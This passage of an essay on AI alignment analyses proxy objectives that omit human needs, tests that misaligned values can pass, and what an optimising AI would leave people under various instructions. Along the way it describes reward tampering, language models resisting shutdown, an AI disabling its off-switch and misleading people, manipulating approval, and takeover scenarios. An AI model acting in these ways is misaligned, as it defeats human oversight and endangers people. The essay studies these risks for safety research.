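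The condition fails if the AI can keep making an exchange that benefits people. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, people's utility is *x* + 2*y* and the AI maximises *y*. Every unit the AI moves from *x* to *y* increases people's utility, so maximising the proxy *y* also maximises their utility.

Diminishing returns rule out such exchanges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility people gain from a little more of it, divided by the amount of the constraint this uses up. They prove that the condition holds if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, as long as utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms and each further unit of an attribute always uses up at least some fixed minimum of the constraint. Most bodily needs have diminishing returns. For example, a second kilogram of food in a day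 is worth much less than the first.

The example with four needs does not strictly fit Theorem 2, because the squares of negative numbers are positive, so pushing a need below 0 would use up resources instead of releasing them. The total would stay at 14.1 however low the bounds were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless say that their website example, which has the same constraint, does fit the theorem.

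### Neth's objections

Neth's first objection to Theorem 2 is that lower bounds in the real world might not be low enough. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can fall below 0. Maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off.

Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than −100, the set of states worth at least −100 includes every state, and the theorem doesn't allow that set to extend to infinity. But such a limit need not change what happens. Neth converts *x* + *y* to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that keeps all outcomes in the same order. The AI behaves exactly as before and people still dislike the result, but the theorem no longer applies. This matters for human survival because it is reasonable to think that there is a limit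 to how bad an outcome can be, perhaps not far below human extinction.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every possible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance.** At least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one.

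Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy does not lead to the best state for people. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy leaves them worse off than they were at the start.

If happiness and beauty start at 3 each, both conditions hold, because the total is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. If they start at 2 each, only Minimal Balance holds. People then get 0.25 more than they started with, but 2.4 less than the best possible total of 6.64. Neth calls this 2.4 shortfall the ideal proxy loss and suggests comparing it with the effort of working out what people really value. If the loss is larger, doing that work is better than using the proxy.

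Actual Balance is very easy to satisfy for bodily needs. There is oxygen in the air now, and any state without it is worse for people than the present, no matter how much food and housing that state contains. Zero oxygen is low enough, so the condition doesn't require a negative amount of oxygen or infinitely bad utility. Neth's objections therefore weaken Theorem 2 but not the worry about survival, which depends only on Theorem 1 and the fact that people can't live without certain things.

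All these results concern the state the AI eventually reaches. They do not show how soon things start to get worse, which Neth considers the most important gap in the model.

### Needs that the proxy includes indirectly

Like the Bit Universe, this model leaves out the links between needs. An AI that maximised the number of living people would keep growing food even though its objective did not include food, because people die without it.

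A proxy can therefore safely leave out anything the AI has to supply to score well. The needs at risk are those that don't raise the score, even indirectly. If the score is the number of living people, the AI has a reason to provide the survival minimum but may have no reason to provide schooling, company, privacy or a say in how people live. Theorem 1 applies to these needs as long as they use even a small amount of a resource that would help the AI keep more people alive.

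### Omitted values and worthless futures

Yudkowsky made a much more sweeping claim about omissions in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
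- A mind that values feelings but not what they are about feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either.
- A mind that does not value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this one is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks that more than one of these omissions would be this bad, though not all of them. He leaves most of the argument to his earlier blog posts.

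Theorem 1 supports part of this claim, because it implies that an omitted value falls to its minimum. Whether the future then becomes worthless depends on how values combine. In the example with four needs, an AI that omits one raises the other three to 5.77 each. If the value of a state is the sum of the four levels, it falls by 13%, from 20 to 17.3, but if it is their product, it falls from 625 to 0. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that novelty, contact with reality and consciousness multiply the value of everything else instead of adding to it. That seems right for consciousness but is less clear for novelty, since a single excellent experience repeated for ever might still be worth something.

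### Including every need with the wrong weights

Even if designers include every human need in an AI's objective, they can get the weights wrong. The amount of harm depends on the shape of the constraint and the form of the objective.

Suppose an AI in the example with four needs gives the first two a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.1. It provides 7.04 of each of the first two and 0.70 of each of the others, in proportion to their weights. If people needed at least 1 of everything to survive, the AI would have to give the neglected needs a weight of at least 1/7.

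Now suppose every unit of every need takes the same amount of resources, so the four levels can add up to at most 20. An AI that maximises the weighted sum of the levels, with a weight of 1.01 on the first need and 1 on each of the others, puts all 20 units into the first need, and everyone dies because of a 1% error. If the AI instead maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the levels, which builds in diminishing returns, it provides 5.04 units of the first need and 4.99 of each of the others. The form of the objective can therefore matter far more than the exact weights.

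A related mistake is to reward something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where the proxy gives an agent a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal. An agent that maximises its average reward stays at that goal and never reaches the final one. Similarly, an AI with a small reward for holding energy might keep storing it while people lacked heat.

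### Three tests that a dangerous AI can pass

Designers cannot read an AI's values directly, but they might test how closely the values match their own. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI could pass such a test and still be dangerous. In their model, researchers train an AI until it is certain to satisfy some test, then release it to optimise the world with ever greater power. The AI's values are defined as catastrophic if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the expected value of the world to people falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's power grows without limit.

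**Agreement on most states.** The first test applies to a world with a finite number of states, which people and the AI each rate from 0 to 1. The AI passes if it disagrees with people about at most a set fraction of the states. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the last one 1.0, so it crashes the trains.

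If people rate no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough for a catastrophe. Twenty switches can be set in more than a million ways, so an AI could agree with people about 99.9999% of the states and still choose the worst. The test is somewhat safer if people rate some states as perfect. An AI that agreed about any of those would be satisfied with it, so its values could be catastrophic only if they were wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

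In the second test, states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The AI passes if its ratings are close enough to people's for nearly all the states in a random sample. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic values always pass, however strict the test. They start with people's own ratings and add a spike at the worst state, so that the AI rates it highest. The spike can be so narrow that a random sample almost never hits it, but an AI that searches for the highest rating will find it.

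If the AI's rating of every state were within 0.01 of people's rating, the state it chose could be at most 0.02 worse than the best one, by people's ratings. But researchers cannot establish such close agreement by checking a sample of states, because the AI's ratings could differ sharply from people's at states between the ones they check.

**Caring about every attribute.** The third test builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The AI passes if its utility rises with every attribute that people value, so it can differ from people only in how it trades one attribute for another. Such an AI always ends up on the efficient frontier, the set of states where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that for any point on the frontier, even the one people like least, some utility function passes the test and has its maximum there.

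Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ingredients for many bad ones. Both choices are on the Pareto frontier, where improving one value means reducing the other, so the AI might serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

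The same thing can happen with the four needs and the original constraint. Suppose the AI maximises

*s*₁ + 0.001 × (*s*₂³ + *s*₃³ + *s*₄³).

This objective rises with every need, so the AI passes the test. But its best state is 10, 0, 0, 0, which scores 10, while 5, 5, 5, 5 scores about 5.4. Moving from 5, 5, 5, 5 to that state cuts the total from 20 to 10, the lowest on the frontier, and the scarcest need from 5 to 0.

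The third test gives some protection. The worst point on the frontier is usually much better than the worst state overall, and an AI that passes the test can bring about that worst state only if the constraints have an unusual shape. This protection may not be enough for survival, because a point on the frontier can still have no food.

### Whether training would produce such values

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass each test, but not that training is likely to produce them. They acknowledge that their spike is not a very natural function, and they expect that, with a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. They would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. There is some evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions, but the probability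 of any particular function depends heavily on how one measures simplicity.

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its account of earlier research on strong optimisation, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats such a measure, or proxy, as the true goal plus an error.

The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very good states. As these errors become more common, strong optimisation goes from useless to harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

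### Holding omitted needs fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model would prevent the harm. Both proofs assume that people's needs have diminishing or constant returns and that the constraint has a suitably regular shape.

One change is to forbid the AI from altering any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes as people do, every gain in the proxy is a gain for people. Suppose the four needs start at 1, 7, 5 and 5, and the proxy includes only the first two. The AI has to leave the others at 5, so its best option is to bring the first two to 5 as well, which raises the total from 18 to 20.

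The rule can also prevent useful changes. If the needs start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the AI can't take anything from the last two to improve the first two, so it can do nothing. To follow the rule, an AI also has to know what it must not change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult because people care about many things, some of which are unknown.

### Updating the proxy

The other change is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This is not enough by itself, because an AI could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. In the worst case, people do best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

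With an efficient AI, people should put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy. When the needs are at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on either of the first two as on either of the others. An AI that maximises the first two will at first make people better off, as in the table above, but people have to change the proxy or stop the AI before the needs pass 5. The guarantee holds only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react.

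Combining the two changes gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds the rest fixed. If four needs start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the AI first moves one need from 1 to 5 and another from 7 to 5. It then does the same with the other two and reaches the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best state under their assumptions.

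Neth doubts that anyone could carry it out. To choose the right attributes, people would have to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true utility, but they use proxies because they can't measure these things. They would also have to keep constant attributes that they can't measure. Using several proxies at once helps only if together they cover everything that matters.

Neth's more modest alternative is "chill optimization". People give the AI the best proxy they can think of, watch whether life gets better or worse, and, if it gets worse, stop the AI and try a better proxy. They need to know only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge. People may not be able to tell whether the AI or something else caused the effects, and the effects may come late. For example, industry could double several times before the full warming from its waste heat appeared.

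The AI also has to let people stop it. Otherwise, updating the proxy fails when people most need it, because an AI that maximises its present objective has a reason to stop people from replacing that objective. Neth notes that language models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, although it is unclear how much of this was role-play. Neth still thinks that building an AI that accepts being switched off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

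## What an AI would have to provide under different instructions about humans

If designers can't list everything people value, they might give an AI a short instruction about humans and hope it covers the rest. A maximiser would fulfil the instruction using whatever method took the fewest resources, and people would get only what that method included.

Some instructions limit how much an AI has to provide. If it only has to keep everyone alive, it can do that and use the rest of its resources for other goals, such as building telescopes. An instruction to make people as happy as possible has no such limit, so the AI would use everything it had to follow it, though people could fare badly under either instruction.

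### Why people are rarely the cheapest means

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues against the common hope that an AI would keep people because they supply something it likes, such as art, truth or interesting conversation. Its example is an AI that likes symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had an odd idea of symmetry by which humans scored very well, it would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person than by keeping the present population. It could also fit in more clones by storing them using few resources than by letting them move around.

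Something similar has happened to hens. Farmers keep plenty of them because nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs. But farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept the hens in awful conditions, and breeders changed them to lay faster. The pressure to treat them better came from people who cared about the hens themselves. Farmers may even stop keeping cows, since several companies are trying to make beef without them.

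The argument is strong when people are a means to something else or interchangeable examples of a type, but it does not apply to a preference about particular people. A mother who wants her son to be happy would not accept a happier boy in his place, or a drug that made him content with nothing. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that an AI that cared about people's welfare for its own sake would be a different case.

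However, today's AI systems learn from human writing, in which caring about someone usually means caring about that person and what they want. Training on it might produce a preference about actual people and their wishes instead of a taste for symmetry. But a system can learn what caring means without coming to care, and even a preference close to the human one may differ in a way that matters. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* compares such a preference to the human wish to preserve nature, which favours pandas over giant earwigs. Many people would also alter the wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living prey. An AI with a similar wish to preserve humans might remove loneliness or music from human life.

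### Keeping people alive

An AI told to prevent human extinction succeeds as long as a viable population exists. If 40,000 people are enough, it could house them in sealed habitats using about 1.6 gigawatts of power, let 199,999 out of every 200,000 people die, and use the rest of the planet to build telescopes. If a record of human DNA counted as keeping the species, nobody would have to be alive. Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risks, estimated in 2017 that information about humans would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computer memory.

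An instruction to keep every living person alive would protect all 8 billion, but the AI would have to cure ageing or fail within little more than a century. Confinement would prevent other deaths using the fewest resources, since a person lying still uses about 75 watts instead of 100 and avoids accidents such as drowning and falls. People would get the survival minimum and superb medical care. If the instruction also covered everyone born later, each birth would add another person who might die, so the AI would do best to prevent births. The AI would have no reason to feed children born later if the instruction covered only people alive now.

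Turchin estimates that a very basic space habitat would take 10 tonnes of material per person, or 80 billion tonnes for everyone, which is one part in 75 billion of the Earth's mass. The 10-tonne figure is optimistic. By Turchin's own numbers, the International Space Station weighs 50 tonnes per crew member, and even decent living on Earth takes more than 25 tonnes per person. Even at 50 tonnes each, the AI would have nearly all the Earth's matter left over.

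An AI told to maximise the number of humans would set aside nothing for telescopes. At 10 tonnes per person, the Earth's mass would be enough for 6 × 10²⁰ people, and at 40 kW each they would use only about 6% of the Sun's output. The AI would therefore run out of nearby matter before it ran out of energy, so it would use as little matter per person as it could. It would leave out parks, because Liu's space colony with parks needs 2,400 tonnes per person, and the same matter would support 240 times fewer people at that standard. The AI might not keep the people who are alive today either, because it could use their food to raise smaller people who eat less.

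### Happiness and approval

Designers who dislike that result might tell the AI to make people happy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that evolution has limited how much pleasure humans feel. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance reduce almost any pleasure that lasts long. An AI that maximised happiness would have a reason to remove these limits with drugs or brain surgery, which use far less energy than travel, schools and interesting work. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such radical changes could destroy parts of human nature that people value.

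What the AI would have to provide also depends on whether it maximises total or average happiness. To maximise the total, it has a reason to keep as many blissful people as it can, giving each only what they need to survive. If it maximises the average, one ecstatic person is enough, because anyone less happy would lower it.

An AI could also aim for approval, perhaps by regularly asking people whether they are satisfied. This might work well while the AI is too weak to manipulate the answers. A more capable AI might find that changing people's minds takes fewer resources than improving their lives. Running on a 1,000-watt chip, it could talk to someone for an hour a day using about 42 watts on average, less than a tenth of the power needed for the decent-living minimum. It could also raise people who had never known anything better, or threaten those who complained. Each of these methods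 would raise expressed approval without producing an outcome that people would accept on reflection.

### A reward signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Designers might hope to send a high reward whenever the world is going well for people and let the agent work out how to bring that about. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a very advanced agent would probably take control of the reward instead.

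Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations of its reward. The reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to make the camera read a 1.

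A piece of paper needs very little energy, but keeping it in front of the camera forever could take an unlimited amount. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human might disturb the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to make that slightly less likely. People would therefore have to compete with it for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". If it won, they would have no energy left for things like growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. Leaving people the 0.8 TW in their food would make the agent only slightly less safe, but it would gain nothing by doing so because its goal does not include them.

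In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen identifies six assumptions behind the conclusion. They include that the agent plans over the long term, has no strong built-in belief that the box is what matters, can run the paper test without risking much reward, and can beat humanity in a direct contest.

One commenter on the essay doubts that an agent would pursue reward just because it understood where the reward came from. A monk may predict that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would replace the monk's present goals with a craving. Similarly, training might use reward to shape an agent's goals without making reward the goal. This is a good objection to applying the argument to every system trained with rewards, but it doesn't apply to an agent that does maximise its reward.

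Designers may also be able to remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes agents that would have no reason to tamper. For example, an agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function. But its reward function could still leave out things people need. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies, including agents that care only about the near future and agents that imitate humans, but they have concerns about all of them.

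### Total welfare

An AI told to maximise total welfare would value welfare wherever it occurs. This could endanger people, because other minds might produce more welfare from the same energy. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at this a "super-beneficiary", and argue that digital minds could qualify in many ways. They would need no farmland or heating. They could copy themselves in moments, think thousands of times faster than people and enjoy the same pleasure repeatedly without tiring of it.

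Their pleasures might also be more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance.

In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life per joule, without counting any difference in quality of life. They conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, all resources should go to "super-beneficiaries", minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, and humanity should perish once it is no longer useful to them.

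The figure of 120 is only an illustration, and the argument assumes that suitably built machines can be conscious. If they can't, the AI would replace people with machines that have no welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gets more from resources than a human does, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds could be very numerous. The distinction matters for deciding whether any one digital mind has a stronger claim than a person, but an AI that simply adds up welfare would ignore it.

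Instead of the utilitarian result, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. This would be almost ideal for total welfare and might be over 90% as good for people as getting everything. Just 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each of 8 billion people 4.8 TW, about as much as all 8 billion together need for a decent living. But an AI that maximises total welfare would not choose this compromise, because giving super-beneficiaries the last 0.01% as well would increase the total. It would leave humans their share only if its goal gave people some extra weight.

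### Informed preferences

Designers could tell an AI to give people what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly, instead of choosing what is good for them. This instruction comes closest to the definition of a human-aligned AI. Most people would presumably want at least the decent-living minimum, company, privacy and a say in their own lives, and probably much more.

An instruction to satisfy preferences has to specify whose preferences count. Otherwise, an AI that maximised the number of satisfied preferences could fill its computers with minds that are very easy to satisfy and ignore everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one such mind, whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. The instruction also has to prevent the AI from changing what people want, since persuading someone to want less may take fewer resources than supplying more.

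Even with both safeguards, the AI would have to find out what people want and settle conflicts between them. One approach is the assistance game, in which the AI starts uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it from the person's behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that this requires a true utility function that the AI could identify. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit many goals.

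### The power to choose

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI should preserve and increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. Earlier work on this idea measured "empowerment", roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase this influence. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

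Heitzig and Potham start with a long list of possible goals and estimate the chance *C* that a person would reach each one, reduced a little for delay. With their suggested setting, the person's power is

*I* = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …).

Someone who can reliably reach any of four goals has a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, the sum would be 4 × ¼ = 1 and the person's power would be 0 bits. The formula therefore favours reliable choices. It also discourages giving people too many options, because the estimates account for the extra mistakes people make when they have more to choose from.

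The AI then combines everyone's power into a single number:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …).

The parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly the AI protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and the AI has resources worth 4 bits of power to divide between two people. An equal split results in *P* = 1, while giving everything to one person results in *P* = −0.09. With a high enough ξ, no gain to others can justify taking a person's last bit of power. Protecting one person against the combined gains of 8 billion others requires a ξ of about 33.

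Under this instruction, the AI would give people much more than they need to survive, since someone who is starving or locked up can reach very few goals. It would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the AI does best by asking for confirmation once before obeying.

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI also usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if they used it. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It could also gain more power than it gave people, such as by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the AI does these things only when they increase human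 power as the formula measures it. People might well object, particularly to losing the power to destroy the AI.

The formula also assumes a fixed set of people. Each extra person adds a positive term to the sum and lowers *P*, so an AI that could influence population size would score higher with fewer people. If it stopped counting people when they died, the death of the least powerful person would raise its score, but if it kept counting them as people with no power, every death would lower the score sharply. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population and about who counts as human to arise when an AI acts on a very large scale.

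The objective should also cover everyone. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simulated grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes that can block the paths of a user and a bystander. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment. Depending on the version of the test, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds. The simulated people followed fixed rules and could not adapt, so the percentages are weak evidence about real life. But the results show that an AI can reduce one person's choices by helping another.

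### Leaving people alone

The most modest instruction is to leave the region where humans live as it is. If this means keeping the region from changing, the AI would have to stop people from changing it too, so they could not build a new city or have a revolution. If it means only that the AI must not cause changes itself, people would keep their freedom, along with their current diseases and wars. The billions who lack a decent living would get no help.

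To leave people alone, an AI would have to stay away from the Earth and also avoid ruining its climate from a distance, as a Dyson swarm could. The AI could otherwise use the rest of the Solar System however it liked.

Researchers have tried to make this instruction precise with impact measures, which penalise an AI for moving the world away from a baseline. Some track which states of the world remain reachable. Yang and colleagues point out that such a measure can miss a loss of control. If an AI took over all farming and delivered the same food as before, every meal would still be available, but people would depend on the AI to eat.

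### Taking resources and harming people are separate tests

The table compares the cheapest way to fulfil each instruction with the survival minimum and the decent-living minimum.

| Instruction | What people would get | What the AI could take |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the species from extinction | Survival minimum for perhaps 40,000 people | Almost everything, including what everyone else lives on |
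| Keep every living person alive | Survival minimum and medical care for all | Everything else |
| Maximise the number of humans | Survival minimum for as many people as possible | Anything that could support more people |
| Maximise happiness or approval | Survival minimum, with altered or manipulated minds | Anything that could raise the score |
| Keep a reward signal high | Nothing | All usable energy |
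| Maximise total welfare | Nothing, if digital minds use energy better | Everything |
| Satisfy informed preferences | What they would choose, probably well above decent living | Whatever people would accept |
| Preserve the power to choose | Probably at least decent living | Whatever does not reduce people's power |
| Leave the human region as it is | What they have now, which for billions is less than decent living | Everything it can use without disturbing the region |

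An AI that maximised the number of humans would devote every resource to people but give them lives that hardly anyone would choose. If it instead satisfied informed preferences, it might use nearly all the matter humans now own without harming anybody, because landowners and governments claim enormous amounts of rock that nobody will ever use. The buildings, roads and goods that 8 billion people need for a decent living would weigh about 220 billion tonnes, or one part in 27 billion of the Earth's mass. People might let an AI have much of the rest if the surface stayed habitable and they got a good share of what the AI made, but a human-aligned AI would leave it alone if they refused.

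How large a share people should insist on is a matter of judgement. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest three minimum levels, and find the case for each weaker than for the one before:

- a fantastically good life for everyone
- a quadrillionth of the reachable universe's resources for each person
- control of perhaps 10% of all resources for present-day humanity as a whole

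The reachable universe contains more than 10²⁰ stars, so a quadrillionth of it would give each person the equivalent of at least 100,000 stars. All 8 billion people together would use less than 0.001% of the total. Even the 10% share would leave most resources to others.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme AI persuasion until better defences exist, so that their consent to such a division is genuine.

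### Turchin's minimal benevolence

Turchin's 2017 estimates come from a draft message to future AIs, including ones that care only about something like paperclips. In it, Turchin argues that treating people well would serve the AIs' own goals. Turchin does not fully define benevolence, on the grounds that almost every previous attempt had flaws, but offers some hints about "minimal benevolence", a world that is acceptable without being ideal.

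In that world, the AI prevents death, extinction and unbearable suffering, and preserves human civilisation. It can cure ageing and other illnesses. People may do whatever they want unless it conflicts with those aims, and the AI does not rewrite their minds against their will. Most people alive now would agree that this world is benevolent. Turchin also describes it as the present world without its worst features, and asks the AI not to look for loopholes.

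The combination is better than most of the single instructions. Preventing death rules out keeping only 40,000 people, and the ban on rewriting minds rules out the ways of making people happy that use the fewest resources. But it ranks preventing death above freedom, so the AI could forbid mountaineering or keep alive someone who wanted to die. It could also persuade most people to agree, and the rest would have no veto. The request to avoid loopholes helps only if the AI cares about what Turchin meant, and an AI that cared about that would hardly need the list.

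Turchin suggests that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on all this. Once it had the Sun's whole output, that would be 48 gigawatts per person, over a million times what a sealed habitat needs per person. If the AI had only today's 20 TW, a millionth would be 20 megawatts, enough for about 500 people in such habitats. A fixed share would therefore be far more than enough later but far too small at the start, unless the AI also left the biosphere working. Turchin recognises that a young AI would be the most dangerous, and estimates that the message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

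## Whether a slight preference for human survival would be enough

Even if an AI's makers fail to align it, training on human writing or a partly successful attempt at alignment could leave it with a slight preference for keeping people alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually reach, so a slight preference might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless expect everyone to die if AIs seize effectively all power against their makers' intentions. Christiano thinks such a takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions of people.

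### A low price is not a reason to pay

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues against the idea that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could send a stranger $77 if he wanted to, but his wealth gives him no reason to. Even if he gave $77 to projects at random until his money ran out, he would fund only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible projects than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

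The analogy rebuts arguments that rely only on the size of the Solar System, since an indifferent AI would not accept even a tiny loss for humanity's sake. It does not show that an AI would be indifferent, and Yudkowsky says it is not meant to. Humanity also differs from a project picked at random because humans would have built the AI, and it would have learned much of what it knew from human writing.

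### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that if an AI gains only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people, even a tiny preference for their survival or their death outweighs the gain. He therefore thinks the argument should be about whether AIs would have such preferences. Most human societies would devote more than a trillionth of their resources to many goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

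Soares answers that he was explaining why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, because many people he talks to have not accepted even that. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But it might satisfy that preference with an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as survival. In his view, getting an AI to care about actual people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

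Another participant objected that many people hear "everyone will die" as a forecast, so saying it misleads them if it is probably false. The participant compared this to climate activists saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he does expect everyone to die, for reasons he had not given in that post.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would come to care about whatever they read about, a tendency that may be a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. But suppose an AI did acquire billions of preferences this way, and one of them made it devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would probably distort this one, and the phrase can be interpreted in many ways. The AI could grant every wish until someone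 wished for humanity's destruction, enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people.

They distinguish an AI with some human values from one that has all of them but gives them little weight. Only the second would use its billionth to give people a good future on a small scale. This is a good reason to think a human-regarding AI would seldom act like a human-aligned one with a small budget. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people would survive under several of the readings on the list, even if they lived badly.

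### The shape of the preference

Two AIs that both care slightly about people can treat them very differently, depending on how the value of a resource changes as people get more of it.

Suppose an AI controls *R* watts, gives *h* watts to people and uses the rest to run telescopes. Its concern for people has weight *w* and its concern for telescopes has weight 1 − *w*. If both kinds of value are linear, meaning that every watt adds as much as the one before, its utility is

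*U* = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × (*R* − *h*).

Suppose an AI values each watt that goes to people at *w* and each watt that goes to its other goals at 1 − *w*. It gives people nothing if *w* is less than one half, whether *w* is 0.49 or a billionth, and everything if *w* is more than one half. Having more resources does not change this, because the AI gives people a watt only if that is the best use of it.

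Now suppose both kinds of value have diminishing returns, so that each doubling of the energy adds the same amount:

*U* = *w* × ln *h* + (1 − *w*) × ln(*R* − *h*).

The best plan makes the last watt equally valuable in both uses, so *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/(*R* − *h*). This simplifies to

*h* = *w* × *R*.

People get a share of resources equal to the weight the AI gives their survival. One billionth of the Sun's output is 385,000 TW, about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even a trillionth is 385 TW, more than the 320 TW that sealed habitats for everyone would need. But a billionth of the 20 TW that humanity uses today is only 20 kW, half of what one person needs in such a habitat.

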